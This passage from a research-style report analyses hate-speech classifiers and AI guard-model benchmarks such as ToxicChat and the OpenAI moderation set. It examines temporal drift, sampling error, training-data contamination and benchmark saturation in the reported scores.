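Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that most models got worse at detecting hateful posts between 2017 and 2022 and better at detecting harmless ones. They suggest that models rely on older meanings of words, for example taking "gammon" to mean ham instead of a political insult. A change in the mix of posts is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern.

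The smallest FLAN-T5 model has an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labels every post harmless. A model that does this has an F1 for harmless posts of 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of harmless posts. The FLAN-T5 model's F1 for harmless posts was 67.1 in 2017 and 82.8 in 2022, which would mean that the hateful share fell from about 50 to about 30 percent.

The researchers' example of decline is mT0-large, whose F1 for hateful posts fell from 50.5 in 2017 to 38.1 in 2022. Given the change in the mix of posts, its scores imply that in both years it caught about 48 percent of hateful posts and let through about 57 percent of harmless ones, which is barely better than chance. For GPT-4o, the changed mix accounts for about 12 of the 16 points lost.

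Most of the models for which the paper lists a training cut-off also had data from 2022 or later, so the dated posts were not newer than their training data. The neologism test is closer to what a platform faces when slang changes, and six of the 20 systems changed their label on more than a tenth of the pairs. But the test does not also replace the original words with ordinary synonyms, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with novelty. Its macro F1 scores are also fragile because they depend on very few hateful sentences. A system that flags nothing scores about 48, which implies that only about 21 of the 341 sentences are hateful.

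*New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) found that moderation services and language models all scored lower on Chinese posts with toxic neologisms than on general ones. Newer language models tended to do better on the neologisms, which suggests that more recent knowledge helps. According to *HALTT* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that classifiers' performance dropped sharply on posts written far from their training period.

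Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, provide data that help to separate age from difficulty. They labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022, choosing half at random and half to cover the whole range of an existing classifier's scores. They then tested three systems on them, with these F1 scores:

| Year | Llama 3 trained on 2020–2023 tweets | GPT-5, untrained on the task | Llama 3 trained on all ten years |
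|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 64.0 |
| 2014 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 66.9 |
| 2015 | 65.2 | 50.6 | 77.3 |
| 2020 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 79.5 |
| 2021 | 90.9 | 69.7 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 90.3 |

Roughly 10 points of the 30-point drop in the first column may be due to the training period. The Llama model trained on all years scored about 9 points higher than the other Llama model for 2013 to 2015 and about 1 point lower for 2020 to 2022. The early tweets must also be harder for some other reason, because GPT-5 and the model trained on tweets from those years do worse on them too. The estimate is rough because each year's test set has only about 200 tweets. The experiment also tests a recent classifier on old tweets, whereas platforms run old classifiers on new ones.

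*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reran older detectors on new text, but language models wrote that text. The results broadly confirmed the weaknesses found in the original study, and OpenAI's newer moderation service was slightly more robust to deliberate attacks than its predecessor. Another language model supplied most of the labels, and it disagreed with human labels on 12 percent of a sample.

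None of these studies runs classifiers from successive years on the same random sample of posts written after the newest classifier. Such a test would show whether a decade of rising benchmark scores reflects better detection, provided it reported AUC, or recall at a fixed rate of false alarms, instead of F1 alone. It would be expensive because hateful tweets are rare. Finding 1,000 of them would mean labelling about 143,000 tweets at HateDay's average rate of 0.7 percent, or about 345,000 at the follow-up's rate of 0.29 percent. HateDay's English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets, so a recall of 50 percent has a margin of error of 11 points, which is too wide to separate most neighbours on a leaderboard.

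## Guard models on ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation set

Harm is rare in the text that people send to AI systems, as it is on Twitter. Markov, Zhang and colleagues reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) that only 3.4 percent of a random sample from OpenAI's users was harmful. Developers of guard models, which screen this text for harm, usually report scores on a few public test sets. Two of the most common are the OpenAI moderation set, released with that paper, and ToxicChat, released a year later.

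### Two test sets with different labels

| | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2022 | October 2023 |
| Text | Web pages and text by language models | Prompts to the Vicuna chatbot |
| Test items | 1,680 | 5,083 |
| Share harmful | About 30% | About 7% |
| Training items | None | 5,083 |
| Labels | Eight categories | Toxic or not, plus a label for jailbreaking |

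Markov and colleagues could not publish their users' text, so they took samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added text that language models had written. The categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus severe forms of the first three. Some samples lack a label for some categories, which means that the label is unknown, according to OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"*. A developer who treats missing labels as harmless will count some correct flags as false alarms. (The 30 percent in the table is an estimate from the accuracy, recall and F1 that a later study published for two language models.)

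*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts. They agreed on 96 percent of a trial batch of 720, but only 7 percent of those were toxic, so two people who each flagged 7 percent at random would agree on 87 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.71, well below HateCheck's 0.93.

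Lin and colleagues write that people labelled only 5,634 of the 10,166 ToxicChat prompts. The researchers accepted the rest as harmless because Jigsaw's Perspective had given them a very low toxicity score. In the trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic prompts. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 11 percent, in which case a perfect guard model would score an F1 of only about 94 on the full test half. The researchers also used GPT-4 to look for missed toxic prompts, so the highest achievable F1 is probably higher.

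ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation set define harm differently from most guard models. ToxicChat borrows its definition from OffensEval, which covers insults, threats and profanity. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the prompt for one NVIDIA guard model lists 23 categories, including malware, copyright and unauthorised advice. A polite request for help pirating a film is unsafe under that list but probably not toxic under OffensEval's definition. Artificial Analysis wrote its own policy for some models, and one of its examples of a safe request is a steamy romance scene between consenting adults. But the OpenAI set counts erotic text as harmful even if it depicts nothing illegal.

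Markov and colleagues found that their classifier beat Perspective on every category that both tools cover in their own test set, but that Perspective won on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. They attribute this to each tool doing best under its own definitions.

### Reported scores since 2023

The first Llama Guard, from Meta, matched or exceeded the moderation tools then available on both sets, according to *Llama Guard* (2023). The table lists F1 scores that developers have reported since ToxicChat came out:

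| Model | Published | ToxicChat | OpenAI set | Trained on ToxicChat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | October 2023 | 72.1 | | Yes |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | January 2024 | 82.2 | | Yes |
| Apple's small guard model | July 2025 | 68.6 | 59.5 | Yes |
| The same, after more training | July 2025 | 57.2 | 61.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | October 2025 | 76.7 | 80.4 | Not stated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | October 2025 | 79.3 | 82.9 | Not stated |
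| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | October 2025 | 79.9 | 82.9 | Not stated |
| GPT-5-thinking | October 2025 | 81.0 | 79.8 | Not stated |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | October 2025 | 81.3 | 82.8 | Not stated |
| LLaDA-Guard | September 2026 | 77.6 | 75.1 | No |
| LR-GUARD, trained on Aegis 2.0 | October 2026 | 70.4 | | No |
| LR-GUARD, trained on ToxicChat | October 2026 | 83.7 | | Yes |

The scores are not fully comparable. Lin and colleagues scored RoBERTa only on the test prompts that people had labelled. If it also flagged 1 percent of the other 2,266 prompts, its F1 would fall from 72.1 to about 69.8. OpenAI's moderation service scored 20.6 in their paper and 61.4 in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), the paper that introduced LR-GUARD. The newer figure is for a later version of the dataset, and the service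 or its cut-off may also have changed.

Some papers use another metric. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports macro F1 on the OpenAI set, where a guard model with an F1 of 80 for harmful text would have a macro F1 of about 86.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers models that label text according to a written policy. For the 2022 test set, OpenAI gave the models its internal policies, which are close to the rules behind the labels. Other developers' guard models apply their own categories, so part of OpenAI's lead on this set may come from the policy text. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt by hand. If a developer revises a benchmark-specific prompt after seeing the scores, the effect can be similar to choosing a cut-off on the test items.

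Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, avoided this problem by testing 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. They also report average precision (AP), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. These are eight of the models:

| Model | Year | ToxicChat, AP | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI set, AP | OpenAI set, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 |
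| ShieldGemma 9B | 2024 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 88.7 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 83.8 | 70.6 | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 2025 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 | 73.0 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2025 | 82.0 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 56.0 | 51.2 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 89.8 | 68.9 | 86.2 | 68.5 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 75.1 |

Qwen3Guard is the best of these eight models at ranking ToxicChat prompts by toxicity, but it comes fifth on F1. Its cut-off is probably wrong for this dataset, and a developer could raise its F1 by adjusting the cut-off on the test prompts, without improving the model. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between average precision and F1 on ToxicChat is only 0.62.

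### Which differences exceed sampling error

Suppose that a guard model correctly flags T harmful prompts and makes E errors of either kind. Its F1 is 2T / (2T + E), with a standard error of roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{2\sqrt{TE(T+E)}}{(2T+E)^2}$$

F1 doesn't count the harmless prompts that a model correctly lets through. ToxicChat's test half has 5,083 prompts, but only about 360 are toxic, so an F1 of 80 has a standard error of 1.6 points. On the OpenAI set, which has about 500 harmful samples, the same score has a standard error of 1.4 points. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired tests, two models need to differ by about 3.2 points on ToxicChat and 2.7 on the OpenAI set for the difference to be statistically significant.

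Many of the gaps in the first table are smaller than that. The version of LR-GUARD trained on ToxicChat leads ToxicChat-T5-Large, which is nearly three years older, by 1.5 points. On ToxicChat, GPT-5-thinking, the Safety Reasoner and both gpt-oss-safeguard models are within 2 points of one another. On the OpenAI set, gpt-oss-safeguard's 3.1-point lead over GPT-5-thinking just reaches that size, but its 2.5-point lead over gpt-oss-120b does not. OpenAI notes that the 0.1-point lead over the Safety Reasoner is not statistically significant.

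Other differences are too large to be chance, though they don't always favour the newer model. Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard by 6 points of average precision on ToxicChat. On the OpenAI set, Llama Guard 3 beats Llama Guard 4 by 5.4 points of F1 and 7.9 points of average precision. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found something similar when it tested 19 guard models on a new dataset built from written safety policies. Later versions in a series handled a wider range of risks, but weren't necessarily better on the common ones.

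The largest effect comes from training on the benchmark's own training half. LR-GUARD's developers trained the same system on each of three datasets and report the F1 on all three test sets:

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

In the table, training on a dataset's own examples adds about 6 points on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and 13 on ToxicChat. Without ToxicChat's training examples, the eight-billion-parameter LR-GUARD scores no higher on ToxicChat than the much smaller RoBERTa did with them in 2023, although the two scores come from different versions of the data. A ToxicChat ranking that doesn't identify which models used the training half therefore mostly reflects differences in training data.

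A model can gain this advantage without anyone looking at a test score, so it isn't adaptive overfitting. Some of the advantage must come from learning Lin and colleagues' criteria for toxicity, which doesn't help a company that uses different criteria. Some may come from near-copies, because people copy jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules) from one another, and a random split would put versions of the same jailbreak in both the training and test sets. The RoBERTa model trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5 percent of jailbreaks but only 68.7 percent of toxic prompts overall, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Grouping similar prompts before splitting the data would show whether near-copies contribute.

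Apple's guard model comes closer to adaptive overfitting. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) say their later experiments aimed mainly to raise the ToxicChat score, and they compared versions on ToxicChat's test half. The extra training raised average precision there from 73.7 to 78.3, while F1 fell by 11 points, presumably because the cut-off no longer suited the model. But average precision also rose on the OpenAI set, from 70.4 to 75.1, which would not have happened if the gain were limited to ToxicChat's test prompts. This evidence is less clean because the team lists the OpenAI set among its datasets for both testing and training, although the training mixture behind these scores doesn't include it.

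### How test prompts get into training data

The labelled OpenAI set has been public since *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced it, so it may be in the training data of any language model trained on web text since then. The unlabelled web pages were already in Common Crawl, an archive that many developers train on. Those pages don't include the labels from OpenAI's raters, so training on them matters much less than training on the labelled file.

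Test prompts can also enter training data through synthetic and machine-labelled sets. The team behind Vicuna released a million conversations from its demo and a related site, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* lists building moderation models among their uses. ToxicChat's prompts come from the same demo. A developer who has a language model label these conversations, or write variations on them, could therefore train on ToxicChat's test prompts without using the ToxicChat dataset itself.

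Developers also mix public benchmarks into their training data. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier flagged the harmless phrase "all immigrants" as hate. They suspected the cause was 21 training examples from HateCheck that contained the phrase, 17 of them hateful. HateCheck is meant only for testing, and because the classifier trained on examples from it, its HateCheck score would be weak evidence of how it handles new sentences.

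*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, published in September 2026, reports overlap between a guard model's training data and its test sets. The developers compared training texts with the test sets by looking for shared three-word sequences, and some stages removed any text with more than 50 percent overlap. After training, they scanned all 736,803 training texts again and found overlap with 21.3 percent of Aegis 2.0's test prompts, including 176 word-for-word matches among 1,964 prompts, even though Aegis 2.0 was one of the sets they had meant to protect.

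For ToxicChat, the overlap was 3.2 percent of all 10,166 prompts, or about 325. Its effect on F1 depends on how many of those prompts are toxic. If toxic and non-toxic prompts overlap at the same rate, only about 23 are toxic, too few to change the F1 much. If most of the 325 are toxic, which is possible because guard developers look for harmful examples, the overlap could cover over 40 percent of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat.

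### What contamination checks can establish

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes three kinds of check. The table adds a test on new prompts:

| Check | What it requires | What a positive result shows | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | The training data | Test text is in the training data | Paraphrases and translations |
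| Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model | The model's word probabilities, plus known and unknown texts for comparison | The model finds the test text unusually familiar | Exposure to the text with exposure to its label |
| Output patterns | Many answers to the same question | The model repeats memorised text | Memorised one-word labels |
| New prompts | Fresh prompts labelled under the old rules | The old score doesn't carry over | Contamination with tuning or harder prompts |

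Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model has trained on the OpenAI set, because the model may have seen the web pages in Common Crawl without the labels. Output patterns are of little use for guard models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", since a confident model would give the same answer every time whether or not it had seen the test set. ToxicChat can't be used to compare prompts from before and after a model's training cut-off, because all its prompts date from the same two weeks.

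Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that no check on a closed model can show that it was never trained on the test data. They therefore want developers to publish a contamination record with each score, with "unknown" allowed as an entry. They also cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks after training on rephrased test items, which word-matching filters fail to catch.

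A private test set prevents leakage of the test items, which is only one of the five causes of inflated scores that Angulo and colleagues describe. A model can still benefit from knowing the documents behind the items, knowing how an event turned out, being familiar with the type of item, or finding the answers during the test. For a guard model, familiarity with the type of item matters most. A model that had learned the four annotators' labelling habits from the training half would still have an advantage on new prompts from the Vicuna demo if the same people labelled them.

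A score well below 100 does not show that a model wasn't trained on the test set. *Gaperon* (2025) reports on versions of the Gaperon language model that were deliberately trained on the test sets of popular benchmarks late in training. Their scores rose to about the level of leading models but did not become perfect. These were not moderation benchmarks, but a guard model with an F1 of 83 on ToxicChat could likewise have trained on many of the answers.

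### Does averaging over many benchmarks help?

Artificial Analysis ranks guard models by their average F1 on three equally weighted sets: 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, which has many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The company ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those ranked, and says it did the analysis independently.

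Averaging the three scores reduces sampling error. If their standard errors are about 1.8, 0.9 and 1.7 points, the standard error of their average is about 0.9. But each XSTest prompt has about eleven times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt, so errors on a few dozen handwritten prompts can outweigh errors on hundreds of real ones.

Averaging scores across benchmarks doesn't remove a bias in one of them. If a model gains 13 points on ToxicChat by training on ToxicChat's own examples, its three-set average rises by more than 4 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Even with eight benchmarks, the number that *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses, the average would rise by 1.7 points.

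The choice of benchmarks can also change which model ranks first. LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1 over Lek and colleagues' six main test sets, at 84.9 against 84.8 for WildGuard. WildGuard would lead by 0.4 points if the OpenAI set were left out, or by 1.3 points if ToxicChat were left out instead. NemoGuard would rank first if the average covered only ToxicChat and the OpenAI set.

A table of separate scores gives developers more ways to win than an average does. Allouah and Duchi found that feedback on many criteria makes a benchmark easier to overfit, because a system only has to be the best for someone. Separate scores also give each model more chances to win by luck. If ten equally good guard models compete on 12 benchmarks with independent chance errors, each has a 72 percent chance of coming first on at least one.

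In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) test Roblox's guard model on 12 public benchmark tasks and report new best results on several, including ToxicChat and BeaverTails. The training data included BeaverTails examples, so the BeaverTails result has the same advantage as LR-GUARD's result on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat result is more informative because the training sources they list do not include ToxicChat.

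If an organiser fixes the benchmarks and weights in advance and publishes only the average, each model again has a single score. This makes overfitting harder, but users who care about one kind of harm would learn less.

### Relabelled sets and new prompts

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) relabelled both sets by asking separately whether a text uses harmful language, whether its author has harmful intent, and whether it gives usable instructions for harm. GPT-4.1 rated each text on six scales, and fixed rules turned the ratings into labels. People checked a sample and largely agreed with the labels.

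On the OpenAI set, the new language labels match the original labels for 86 percent of the texts, the intent labels for 75 percent and the instruction labels for 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the new labels are sensible. But about 70 percent of the set is harmless, so calling every text harmless would match the original labels about as often as the instruction labels do. The low match doesn't make the instruction labels wrong either, because the original categories weren't only about instructions.

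The results for ToxicChat are harder to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 55 percent accuracy and 16 percent recall on harmful intent. For both figures to be right, at least 43 percent of the prompts must be labeled as harmful in intent, unless the model flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Lin and colleagues' raters found 7 percent of prompts toxic. Under the original labels, GPT-5.2's F1 is reported as 81, but 91 percent accuracy and 92 percent recall on data with 7 percent toxic prompts imply an F1 of about 59. These figures cannot be used to judge whether newer language models have made progress on ToxicChat.

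The newer test sets don't consist of ordinary prompts. Roblox built a benchmark of 2,872 examples by having staff write attacks on a language model and policy experts label the answers. Nandwana and colleagues created it partly because they consider existing benchmarks saturated. It includes only 14 examples of child exploitation. It has 85 examples of hate and discrimination, so a recall of 80 percent in that category has a margin of error of 8.5 points.

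The missing experiment is to draw a new random sample from the Vicuna team's million conversations, excluding everything in ToxicChat, and have people label it under Lin and colleagues' instructions. Testing all the models in the tables above on this sample would show how much of each score depends on ToxicChat's particular test prompts. The texts are already public, but the labels would be new. With 5,000 prompts, the comparison could detect a drop of about 4.5 points for a single model and a smaller drop for a group of models.

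Evidence from real traffic suggests that a change in the source of the text would affect scores more than any overfitting to the test prompts. Markov and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on three sets of data and tested each version on text from OpenAI's users. For hate, average precision was 42 percent after training on 90,000 public examples, 55 percent after adding 69,000 synthetic examples, and 84 percent after also adding 60,000 labelled examples from users. Precision also falls when harmful texts are rarer. A guard model with 80 percent precision and recall on the OpenAI set would have a precision of about 24 percent if 3.4 percent of texts were harmful.

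### Saturated tests of disallowed content

AI developers also test whether their chatbots produce hateful or otherwise disallowed content when asked. The chatbot writes an answer, and another language model grades it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its recent models had saturated its standard test of this kind, so it no longer gave a useful signal of progress. The company planned to stop publishing the results and rely on a newer set called Production Benchmarks, which has longer and less straightforward conversations.

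The old test combined hate, threats, threatening harassment and extremist propaganda into one score, and the new one separates them. The table shows the percentage of answers that the grader did not find unsafe:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, hate combined | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| New test, non-violent hate | 89.5 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 86.8 |
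| New test, threatening hate | 89.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| New test, threatening harassment | 83.2 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 77.8 |
| New test, extremism | 93.2 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 92.1 |

On the old test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had a perfect score for hate and a slight lead over gpt-oss-120b. On the new test, it trails gpt-oss-120b in all four categories, by up to 7 points. OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models as chatbots and tested them as such only because someone might use them that way. It doesn't report the number of conversations or error margins, so readers can't tell which of these gaps could be due to chance.

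The old test was saturated in the strict sense, with scores so close to 100 that a few grading mistakes could decide the order. The best reported scores on ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation set are in the low 80s. OpenAI has kept using its 2022 set. Its *omni moderation information for developers* includes results on the set for a moderation model from September 2024, and OpenAI used the set again for gpt-oss-safeguard a year later.

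OpenAI now also has an internal classification test that counts an answer as correct only if the model applies several policies to a text without a mistake. The Safety Reasoner gets 52.2 percent right, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3 and gpt-oss-120b 32.5, whereas all three are within 2.5 points of one another on the 2022 set. The internal test leaves far more room for improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its labels or know how often the company has used it to choose between models.
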